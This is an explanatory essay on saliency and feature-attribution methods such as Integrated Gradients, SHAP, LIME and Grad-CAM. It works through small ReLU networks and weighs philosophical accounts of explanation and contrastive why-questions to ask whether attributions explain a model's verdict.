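# Can saliency-style attributions explain a model's verdict?

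## What saliency methods compute

Saliency methods, also called feature-attribution methods, are techniques for explaining a machine-learning model's output on a particular input. They give a number to each part of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph, word of a sentence, or field of a loan application. A large number should mean that the part mattered a great deal to the output, and a number near zero should mean that it mattered little. Many methods also use negative numbers for parts that counted against the output. The full list of numbers is called an attribution, and an attribution drawn over an image as a heat map is called a saliency map.

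Most of the methods in use today appeared between 2013 and 2017, though some of the mathematics is older. SHAP rests on a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The methods remain common. *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, reports a survey of researchers and practitioners in which feature attribution was the most popular class of method, at 70.6 per cent, with 16 different techniques in use within that class. People who find explanations useful may have been more likely to take part, which would inflate that percentage. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes that SHAP values inform two of the safety documents for clinical software in Britain's National Health Service. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) applies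 a SHAP-style method to a language model that writes and summarises code, and reports 37 practitioners' judgements of the results. *TRACE* (2026), a governance framework for AI systems in production, reviews SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients.

A person who receives an attribution usually wants to know why the model gave its output. Saliency methods compute quite different things, so whether an attribution can explain the output depends on what the method computes.

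### Scores, verdicts and two small networks

A model here is a function f that takes a list of features x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a number, the score. For a classifier, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the score of one class. The score may be a probability or a logit, the raw number that a network converts into a probability at its last step. The verdict is the decision based on the score, such as choosing the class with the highest score or refusing a loan whose score falls below a cut-off. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) sets the cut-off at zero, so a positive score means that the object is in the picture.

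Saliency methods work on a score, so the user's choice of score matters. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw class scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. When they generated images to maximise a class, they noted that a class's probability can rise only because the scores of the other classes fall.

Two very small networks can show how the methods differ. Both are built from rectified linear units, where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each network takes two inputs between 0 and 1, and its verdict is "yes" when its score exceeds 0.5.

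- The "either" network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).
- The "both" network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The score of "either" climbs with the sum x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, and then stays flat at 1. The score of "both" stays at 0 until the sum reaches 1, and then climbs. When the inputs are all-or-nothing, the first network behaves like a logical "or" and the second like a logical "and":

| Input | "Either": score and verdict | "Both": score and verdict |
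|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, no | 0, no |
| (1, 0) | 1, yes | 0, no |
| (0, 1) | 1, yes | 0, no |
| (1, 1) | 1, yes | 1, yes |

Most methods also need a baseline, a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of the features. Throughout, the input to explain is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Both networks score 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

### Gradients and single-feature removal

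The oldest saliency map for deep image classifiers is the plain gradient. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives

∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at the input x.

A basic gradient saliency map shows the absolute value of the score's derivative with respect to each pixel, taking the largest value across the channels for colour images. A single backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. The map is meant to show which pixels need to change least to affect the score most.

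At (1, 1), the quantity inside the ReLU of "either" is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The unit is off, and a small change to an input leaves it off, so the gradient is (0, 0). The quantity inside the ReLU of "both" is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The unit is on and passes every small change through to the score, so the gradient is (1, 1). Some methods multiply each derivative by the corresponding input, which changes nothing here because both inputs equal 1.

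Removal replaces the infinitesimal change with a whole one. It sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others alone, and records the drop in the score:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ).

Saliency methods are used to estimate how much of a model's score would be lost if one feature alone were absent. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus did this for images by covering portions of them and observing how the classifier's output changed. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) counts 26 methods, including SHAP and LIME, that simulate removing features in various ways.

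Removing x₁ changes the input from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The "either" network still scores 1, so x₁ gets 1 − 1 = 0. The "both" network's score falls from 1 to 0, so x₁ gets 1 − 0 = 1. By symmetry, x₂ gets the same value as x₁ in each network. Removal therefore gives (0, 0) for "either" and (1, 1) for "both", the same as the gradient.

The pair of zeros is awkward because the two inputs together raised the score from 0 to 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the "either" network to illustrate this problem, which it calls saturation. Either input alone can bring the score to its ceiling, where neither a small change nor the loss of one input affects it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The score rises from 0 to 1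 between x = 0 and x = 2, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect the gradient along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives feature i the number

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope of the score with respect to xᵢ along that line, and the factor in front is the distance that xᵢ covers. Their product measures how much of the change in the score came from the change in xᵢ when all the features move together in proportion. In practice, software approximates the integral by adding up the gradients at 20 to 300 points.

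For the two networks, the line runs through the points (α, α), where the inputs sum to 2α. In "either", the slope with respect to each input is 1 while 2α is below 1, which is the first half of the line, and 0 afterwards. The average slope is 0.5 and each input changes by 1, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5). In "both", the slope is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so the average slope and the attribution are the same as in "either".

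The Shapley value takes the features to be players who join a game one at a time. Let v(S) be the worth of a set S of features. In the simplest version v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The last bracket is what the feature adds when it joins S. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. So the question is how much a feature adds to the score on average, over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

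Two inputs can be added in two orders, and each input comes first in one of them. In "either", the first input added raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input averages (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. In "both", the first adds nothing and the second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each input averages (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The Shapley values are therefore (0.5, 0.5) for each network, the same as Integrated Gradients.

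Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which is smaller along the entire line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. They call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

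SHAP is a family of Shapley values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name and defined v(S) as the expected score given only the values of the features in S. The baseline is then a distribution of inputs, and the attributions add up to the difference between the actual score and the average score. The conditional distribution is usually unknown, so software has to estimate it. Researchers are still working on how to do this, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is a recent attempt. Other versions of SHAP assume that the features are independent, or use a single baseline as above.

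These versions can give very different attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that takes two features, x and y, and computes y². In nearly all the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2 with equal chance, but in one rare case both are 5. The model outputs 25 on that case, against an average of about 2.5. Conditional Shapley values split the difference of 22.5 equally between x and y. They give 11.25 to x, even though the model ignores it, because knowing that x is 5 is enough to infer that y is 5. Shapley values with a single baseline give x zero. Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten features had no weight but still received non-zero conditional attributions.

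Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a dispute in which some researchers argue that conditional values confuse association with causation, and others reply that the alternative evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data. The y² example counts against the conditional version if the aim is to find out what the model itself computes, but crediting x may be reasonable if the aim is to find out which facts about a person predict the model's score.

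### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, stands a simpler model in for the original one near a given input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, represent a text as a row of on/off switches, one per word, and an image as a row of switches for patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME turns off random groups of switches, which deletes the words or greys out the patches, and records the model's score each time. It then fits a weighted sum g of the switches to those scores by minimising

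Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

In this formula, z′ is a setting of the switches and z is the corresponding altered input. The term π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) gives more weight to altered inputs at a small distance D from the original, and Ω(g) keeps g simple, in practice by capping the number of features. The attribution consists of the weights in g, the short weighted sum that best imitates the model near this input.

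The size of that neighbourhood affects the attributions. Suppose that LIME tries each of the four switch settings of the small networks once, that D² counts the switches that are off, and that g may include a constant. With q = exp(−1/σ²), the fit gives each input q/(1 + q) in "either" and 1/(1 + q) in "both". These values both approach 0.5 as σ grows, as with the Shapley value, and approach 0 and 1 as σ shrinks, as with the gradient. At σ = 1 they are about 0.27 and 0.73. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weighting of the switch settings under which such a fit returns the Shapley values exactly. This weighting forces g to match the model when all the switches are on and when all are off.

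Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94 per cent accuracy. For one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either belief. Discoveries like this made these methods popular with developers.

### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Grad-CAM attributes a class score to regions of an image. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, that each show where some visual pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) average the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight αₖ per map Aₖ, and compute ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ). The ReLU discards regions that count against the class. On the networks they used, the result was a 14 by 14 grid, stretched to the size of the image. This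 map separates the cat from the dog in the same photograph, but they concede that at this resolution it is unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score at the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then among those of the next layer down, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, neuron i receives from neuron k the share

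Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where Rₖ is the relevance that k holds, aᵢ is the activity of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight of the connection. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues present the method as a set of constraints that several different rules can satisfy, so two people who use it need not get the same map. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed as their own answer to saturation, works backwards through the network in a similar way, but divides up the differences between each neuron's activity on the input and its activity on the baseline.

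### Baseline, completeness, linearity and implementation invariance

Attribution maps are hard to check against the truth, so researchers often judge a method by its formal properties. Whether the scores are faithful to the model is a separate question, to be tested by experiment. Several of the properties refer to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal in it, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. But *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) finds that an all-zeros baseline gives counterintuitive results for a linear model whose features include height, weight and gender, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. An average person is a better baseline there, although anyone of average height then gets an attribution of exactly zero for height. Choosing a baseline means choosing a foil,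 the "that" in the question "why this rather than that?"

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the score minus the baseline's score:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

Integrated Gradients has this property because the slopes along a path add up to the total climb. Shapley values have it because, in any order of arrival, the successive gains take the score from its baseline value to its actual one. For the two small networks the total should be 1:

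| Method | "Either" | Sum | "Both" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Single-feature removal | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

Completeness lets people describe attributions as shares of a network's score. Sundararajan and colleagues report that in one molecule, pairs of atoms with a bond between them contributed 46 per cent of the score. But completeness fixes only the total of the attributions. In the example of the "or" and "and" networks, the two complete methods return the same numbers for both networks, while the two incomplete methods return different numbers for each.

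Linearity requires that if a model computes a × f₁ + b × f₂, its attributions are a times those for f₁ plus b times those for f₂. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) mentions the natural case, an ensemble of models that vote with different weights. The small networks are another case, since the scores of "either" and "both" always add up to x₁ + x₂. That sum is a linear model, and every method in the table gives it attributions of (1, 1) at the input (1, 1). The two attributions in each row must therefore add up to (1, 1), and they do, so a method that gives less to "either" has to give more to "both".

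*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers methods that are complete and linear and that give nothing to a feature the model ignores. It proves that on a smooth model any such method equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that comes from the model's curvature. It also bounds the remainder under a further continuity condition. The "either" and "both" networks are straight except for one sharp bend, and the whole gap between (0, 0) or (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) comes from that bend.

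Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same score on every input always receive the same attributions, however different they are inside. Gradients, removal and Integrated Gradients have the property because they use nothing except the values and slopes of f. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP as invariant too, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation as methods that are not. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate the failure with two networks:

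- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Some saliency methods can give different attributions to two networks that return the same score on every input. One such pair is ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT, with its simplest rule for ReLUs, gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second.

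Sundararajan and colleagues criticize DeepLIFT because it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Two training runs can arrive at the same function with different weights, and they see no reason for the attributions to differ when that happens. But an attribution that depends only on the function can't show which of several possible computations produced the score. They acknowledge this limit in their own method, integrated gradients, which does not address the interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network".

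## What an explanation of a verdict must explain

An attribution can have all the formal properties just described and still not explain a verdict. Philosophers of science divide an explanation into the explanandum, which is what someone wants explained, and the explanans, which explains it. If a bank's model refuses a loan, the explanandum is the statement that the model refused it, and a list of attributions is one candidate for the explanans.

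### Deducing the verdict

The modern debate begins with Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), which treats an explanation as a kind of deductive argument. In one of its examples, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before rising. The premises, called the explanans, include particular facts, such as that the thermometer is a glass tube containing mercury, and general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury, so its level drops. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands more than the glass and its level rises. Anyone who knew the facts and the laws could have predicted both movements.

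This is the deductive-nomological account, from the Greek word for law. It sets four conditions:

- The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction needs them.
- Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
- The statements in the explanans are true.

The small "either" network fits this pattern well. Its formula and cut-off serve as the laws. Together with the particular facts that x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, they imply that the score is 1 and the verdict is "yes".

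We can also deduce the verdict from an attribution. By completeness, the baseline score of 0 plus the two Integrated Gradients attributions of 0.5 gives the score, 1, so the verdict is "yes". But any two numbers that sum to 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1 or 7 and −6, would allow the same deduction. Requiring a method that guarantees completeness doesn't solve this problem, because such methods are easy to invent. For example, a method that gives the first feature the whole difference between the score and the baseline's score, and every other feature zero, is complete for every network and input. If the first field on a loan form were the applicant's surname, this method would attribute the whole difference to the surname for every applicant.

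Hempel and Oppenheim saw that deducing a fact from a law and true premises isn't enough to explain it. For example, one could combine the law that all metals conduct heat well with the premise that either Mount Everest is snowcapped or the Eiffel Tower is a metal object that conducts heat badly. The premise is true because Everest is snowcapped, and the law rules out the second alternative, so the snow on Everest follows from a law about metals. They blocked such arguments by excluding any premise that, given the law, people could verify only by verifying the fact to be explained. The surname method breaks this rule, since nobody can work out its one non-zero number without already having the score. Shapley values have a similar problem, because every order of adding the features ends with the model's actual score. Integrated Gradients does better, since software can add up slopes at points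 short of the input. But the deduction still uses only the total of the attributions, so swapping the individual values around would make it no worse.

Later critics found deductions that meet all four conditions and still explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the best-known cases. In one, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, and this explains the shadow's length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the sun's angle and the same laws, but this doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

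Deducing a score from its attributions doesn't explain the score, just as deducing a pole's height from its shadow doesn't explain the height. The network computes the score from the inputs and its weights, and an attribution method then calculates the attributions from the network's scores or gradients. An attribution may still be good evidence of which features produced the score, as a shadow is good evidence of a pole's height. In that case the features and the network explain the score, and the attribution is useful only if it is right about them.

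The other famous problem is irrelevance. Suppose a witch hexes some table salt by touching it with her wand. All salt hexed this way dissolves in water, so one can deduce that this sample will dissolve, but the hex has nothing to do with why it dissolves. Similarly, one can deduce the y² model's score from its conditional Shapley values and the average score, even though half the credit goes to x, which the model doesn't use.

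A common diagnosis is that these arguments leave out causes. The pole causes the shadow and not the reverse, and the hex causes nothing.

### Are neural networks already explainable?

If deduction from laws and facts were enough, people could already explain every verdict of a neural network. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, defend roughly this conclusion. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue, and that agreed with expert assessments 90 per cent of the time in a clinic. They explain it in four ways:

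- On the deductive-nomological account, the verdict on one mammogram follows from the pixel values, the network's weights and connections, and the rule that the image goes to the most probable class.
- On the inductive-statistical account, which Hempel devised for events that laws make only probable, the training procedure and the training data explain why the network's verdicts are likely to be accurate.
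- On Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, the explanation traces signals from node to node until they produce the output.
- On the "new mechanist" account, the explanation describes the nodes and layers as parts and their signalling as an activity.

None of these accounts limits how complex an explanation can be. A deduction with a million premises can still explain, and so can a complicated mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that a more complex network is harder to understand but no less explainable. They think people who call networks unexplainable usually mean that they can't understand the explanations. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand.

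They hold that an irrelevant premise, such as the one about hexed salt, makes a deductive explanation much worse but doesn't disqualify it. The drawback is that, by this standard, the deduction from an attribution might also count as an explanation, though a poor one. The full list of a network's weights is also partly irrelevant, because it includes connections from units that were switched off and so contributed nothing to this verdict.

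Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, objects that their thesis is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is whatever physically or computationally produced the output, because then every output has one, whether or not anyone finds it. Páez considers it false if an explanation is a true description that somebody can give, because a true description of the network exists but people can't get at it.

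Páez gives several reasons for this, and they are not equally strong. One is that training data do not single out one set of weights, so nobody can verify which of many equivalent networks produced the output. This is an obstacle for an outsider who can only query the model, but a developer who has the file can read the weights, even if many other sets would have worked as well. Another is that even someone who can see every weight can't tell how the weights relate to the original features, because the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. That is true of large networks, but Erasmus and colleagues could reply that it concerns understanding rather than explanation. For the two small networks, the full computation fits on one line and shows how "either" differs from "both", which the attributions (0.5, 0.5) do not.

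Páez also argues that weights are not laws. Hempel required laws to be general, and a trained network's weights are particular facts about one artefact. This counts against calling the explanation deductive-nomological, but a network's formula determines its output on every possible input, including those it never receives. On James Woodward's later account, generalisations like this can explain without being laws of nature.

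The dispute leaves a practical problem for the person who was refused a loan, because an explanation made up of millions of numbers is of little use to her. Saliency methods are attractive because they offer an explanation short enough to use, but it still has to be true of whatever it is meant to explain.

### The model and the world

People who ask for an explanation of a verdict may want to know why the model gave this output, or what facts about the world make the output right. When Erasmus and colleagues apply the inductive-statistical account, they move from one mammogram's classification to the classifier's accuracy, which depends on mammograms and radiologists as well as on the network.

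Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, draw a similar line between narrow and broad explainable AI. In the narrow sense, the aim is to explain how the model works. In the broad sense, researchers may treat the model as a reliable instrument and use it to learn about the data and the processes behind them. Some methods serve only one of these aims. Particle physicists, for example, have statistically removed a known physical quantity from their data to see whether a network's performance collapsed. When it did, they learned that the network had been using that quantity, but not how. Boge and Mosig say LIME can serve either aim, by helping someone understand a model's individual decisions or by picking out patterns in the data that lead a scientist to a mechanism in nature.

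A "faithful" explanation could be faithful to the model or to the events it predicts, so the demand for one is ambiguous until someone says which. The two explanations can differ even when the model is always right. Suppose a model forecasts storms perfectly from a barometer reading. The reading explains the forecast but not the storm, which the fall in air pressure helped cause. An attribution that gives the reading all the weight is correct about the model but would be badly wrong as an explanation of the storm.

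### A feature that only cancels noise

The clearest case of this split is a suppressor variable, a feature that improves predictions without being predictive by itself. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure also varies with age, a good model has to correct for age.

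In a simplified version, let y be the part of a patient's raised blood pressure that comes from the disease, and let s be the part that comes from age. The two are independent. The model receives the total rise and the part to be expected at the patient's age:

x₁ = y + s and x₂ = s.

The best possible model is f(x) = x₁ − x₂, which recovers y exactly. A patient with y = 3 and s = 2 has x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2, so the score is 3. If the model diagnoses the disease only for scores above 4, the verdict is "healthy".

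With a baseline of (0, 0), both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give x₁ an attribution of 5 and x₂ an attribution of −2. Without x₂, the score would have been 5 and the verdict "ill". Yet x₂ alone gives no information about y, because the disease is equally common at every age. Conditional Shapley values, which account for how features vary together, don't remove the problem. If y and s follow normal distributions with mean zero and equal variance, x₁ gets 2.75 and x₂ gets 0.25. The attribution to x₂ is smaller and has changed sign, but it isn't zero, because x₂ is informative about y once x₁ is known.

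Haufe and colleagues propose that a non-zero attribution should indicate a statistical association between the feature and the thing the model predicts. They argue that attributions without such an association mislead people. Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both main versions of SHAP all fail this test. A doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with a disease may reject a good model because it gives age a large attribution. A scientist may look for a link that doesn't exist. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex may suspect discrimination, when the model could be using sex to remove its influence from another feature.

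One could reply that the attributions are correct about the model, since the formula gives x₂ a weight of −1 and changing x₂ alone changes the score. Haufe and colleagues say that in an example of this kind, intervening on the suppressor would not even affect the output. Whether it does depends on where the intervention takes place. If the patient were older, so that s was 4 instead of 2, x₁ would rise to 7 and x₂ to 4, and the score would still be 3. If a clerk typed 4 for x₂ and left x₁ at 5, the score would fall to 1. Ageing changes both numbers because x₁ and x₂ both depend on s in the world, while the typing error occurs at the model's input, where x₂ can change without x₁.

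The reply works for the question about the model but doesn't help with the question about the world. Suppose another model also computes x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is a household's income, x₂ is its spending and the model predicts its savings. An input of (5, 2) again gives a score of 3 and attributions of 5 and −2. If income and spending vary independently, spending alone helps predict savings. The formula, input and attributions are the same as in the medical case, but x₂ has a different relation to the true value being predicted. No one could discover that relation from the attributions, however accurately they describe the model. Haufe and colleagues are therefore right that judging a doctor's or an auditor's case also takes knowledge of how the data arose.

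### Same verdict, different attributions

Different models can also reach the same verdict and receive different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often this happens on 24 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and criminal justice. For each dataset, the study trained four models built from decision trees and one linear model, a logistic regression, and repeated the training with three random seeds. It then computed each model's SHAP values on the test cases where all five models gave the same verdict, about 68 per cent of the total. This produced 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models.

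The measure of agreement was rank correlation, which is 1 when two attributions put the features in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of the comparisons. It averaged 0.676 for pairs of tree-based models and 0.415 for pairs of a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In 76.8 per cent of pairs, the attributions differed on at least one of the top three features, which are the ones people look at most. In COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, a tree-based model gave most weight to prior convictions and the logistic regression gave most weight to age among defendants whom both kinds of model rated as high-risk.

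Thackshanaramana concludes that the kind of model drives the disagreement. The kind of model should have some effect. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value depends only on the feature's value, weight and average. A tree-based model can also learn that education matters more for people with long experience, and the SHAP value for education then varies with experience.

The size of the effect is less certain. With LIME, on five of the datasets, the gap between the two averages was only 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP. The study also used different SHAP software for the tree-based models and the logistic regression, which may account for part of the gap. In another experiment, pairs of XGBoost models, which are tree-based, agreed perfectly when trained with different random seeds, and Thackshanaramana takes this to rule out chance variation in training. But under XGBoost's default settings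 the seed changes little, so the experiment may have compared identical models. Neural networks are a better check. The correlation fell below 0.5 in 34.4 per cent of comparisons between two networks, not far from the 40 to 49 per cent for models of different kinds.

The attributions may still be right about the models. The models had to agree only on the verdict for these cases, and they could differ in their scores and on every other input. Similarly, "either" and "both" agree at (1, 1) but not on every input. Implementation invariance guarantees two models the same exact SHAP values from the same baseline only if their scores match on every possible input.

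The results do pose a problem for anyone who wants to learn about the world from a single model. If two models of similar accuracy rank the factors in a defendant's history differently, neither ranking can simply be read as the reason he is likely to reoffend. The results also show that when an institution chooses a type of model, it partly chooses which reasons people will hear.

The defendant can still ask why the model rated him high-risk, and that question has an answer even if the rating was a mistake. From here on, the thing to be explained is the model's verdict on a particular input, right or wrong.

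## Why this verdict rather than another

A defendant who asks why a model rated him high-risk may want to know why the rating was high rather than medium, or why he got it when his co-defendant did not. The answer to one question may be useless for the other. Philosophers call such questions contrastive and call the alternative that did not happen the foil.

### The contrast class and the difference condition

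"Why did Adam eat the apple?" is ambiguous, as van Fraassen points out in *The Scientific Image* (1980). A speaker who stresses "apple" wants to know why Adam chose it over the other fruit in the garden, while one who stresses "eat" may want to know why he did not hand it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the second question but not to the first.

On van Fraassen's account, a why-question has a topic (the fact to explain), a contrast class (a set of alternatives that includes the topic) and a relevance relation, which fixes the kind of reason the speaker wants. Asked why someone died in a car crash, a doctor may cite a haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence and a town planner the tall shrubs at the corner, and all three may be right.

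A good answer favours the topic over the rest of the contrast class, and sometimes nobody has such an answer. Paresis strikes a small minority of people with untreated syphilis and nobody else. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers don't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But that doesn't answer someone who asks why he has paresis and the other members of his country club don't, if all of them have had untreated syphilis too.

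Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives a causal version of this idea, called the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Suppose a car is belching black smoke. Many causes of the smoke, such as the fuel, also make the car run normally, and removing one might only stop the engine. To explain why the car is smoking rather than running normally, one must cite a cause that is absent when it runs normally.

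Lipton compares this with a proposal by the philosopher David Lewis, who would explain why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979, and an invitation from Monash explains why. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain his choice, but it would still pass Lewis's test. Lipton's condition would exclude the Monash invitation in that case, because the Oxford invitation is its counterpart.

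Lipton admits that his condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two loan applicants. When a model labels a single photograph "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", there is one case with two possible outcomes, and Lewis's test is easier to apply.

### Is every why-question contrastive?

Lewis distinguishes plain why-questions from contrastive ones. Dennis Temple and John Carroll hold that the contrastive question "Why P rather than Q?" only combines "Why P?" with "Why not Q?". Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, holds instead that every why-question is contrastive. On this view, "Why P?" asked with no particular foil in mind means "Why P rather than not P?".

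One of Lipton's examples counts against Temple and Carroll. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers*. His preference for contemporary plays over older ones explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he went out at all. Carroll replies that the preference does explain why he saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers that a man who hates contemporary plays and loathes older ones has the same preference, but nobody would cite it to explain why he went to the theatre. Only the contrastive question lets people take it for granted that Lipton went to one of the two plays.

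The dispute matters less for classifiers. A model that picks the class with the highest score picks A only because A's score exceeds all the others, so the classes it could have picked are already the contrast class for any question about its verdict. With only two classes, "why yes?" and "why yes rather than no?" are the same question. With a thousand, the answer can depend on the choice of foil, yet many saliency maps use only one class's score.

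### Three logits

Suppose a model chooses among three classes, with these logits:

- A = 3x₁ + x₂
- B = 3x₁ − x₂
- C = 0

At the input (1, 1) the logits are 4, 2 and 0. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. This gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the verdict is A.

Multiplying the gradient of A's logit by the input gives the attribution (3, 1), so x₁ seems to matter three times as much as x₂. To explain why the model chose A rather than B, we can apply the same method to the difference between their logits, A − B = 2x₂, which gives (0, 2). x₁ raises both logits equally, so only x₂ separates them. For A rather than C, the attribution is again (3, 1). Because the logits are linear, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and single-feature removal all give the same numbers with a baseline of (0, 0).

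A linear method needs no new software for this, since subtracting B's attribution of (3, −1) from A's (3, 1) gives (0, 2). But plain gradient maps show absolute values, so the maps for A and B would both be (3, 1), and subtracting them would give (0, 0), as if nothing distinguished the two classes. With such maps, and with Grad-CAM, which discards negative regions, one has to subtract the logits before computing the map.

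### Adding the same function to every logit

Subtracting 3x₁ from each logit gives A = x₂, B = −x₂ and C = −3x₁, which equal 1, −1 and −3 at the input, each 3 lower than before. The probabilities stay the same at every input.

| Attribution at (1, 1) | Original logits | After subtracting 3x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| A rather than B | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| A rather than C | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

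The attribution for A alone no longer contains its largest number, while the contrastive attributions are unchanged. The model gives every input the same verdict with the same confidence as before.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state the argument in general form. The probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)),

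where fᵢ is the logit of class i. If someone adds the same function g(x) to every logit, the factor exp(g(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g. Since g can be any function, a suitable choice of g can give a single logit any gradient at all. In the difference fᵢ − fⱼ, g cancels again.

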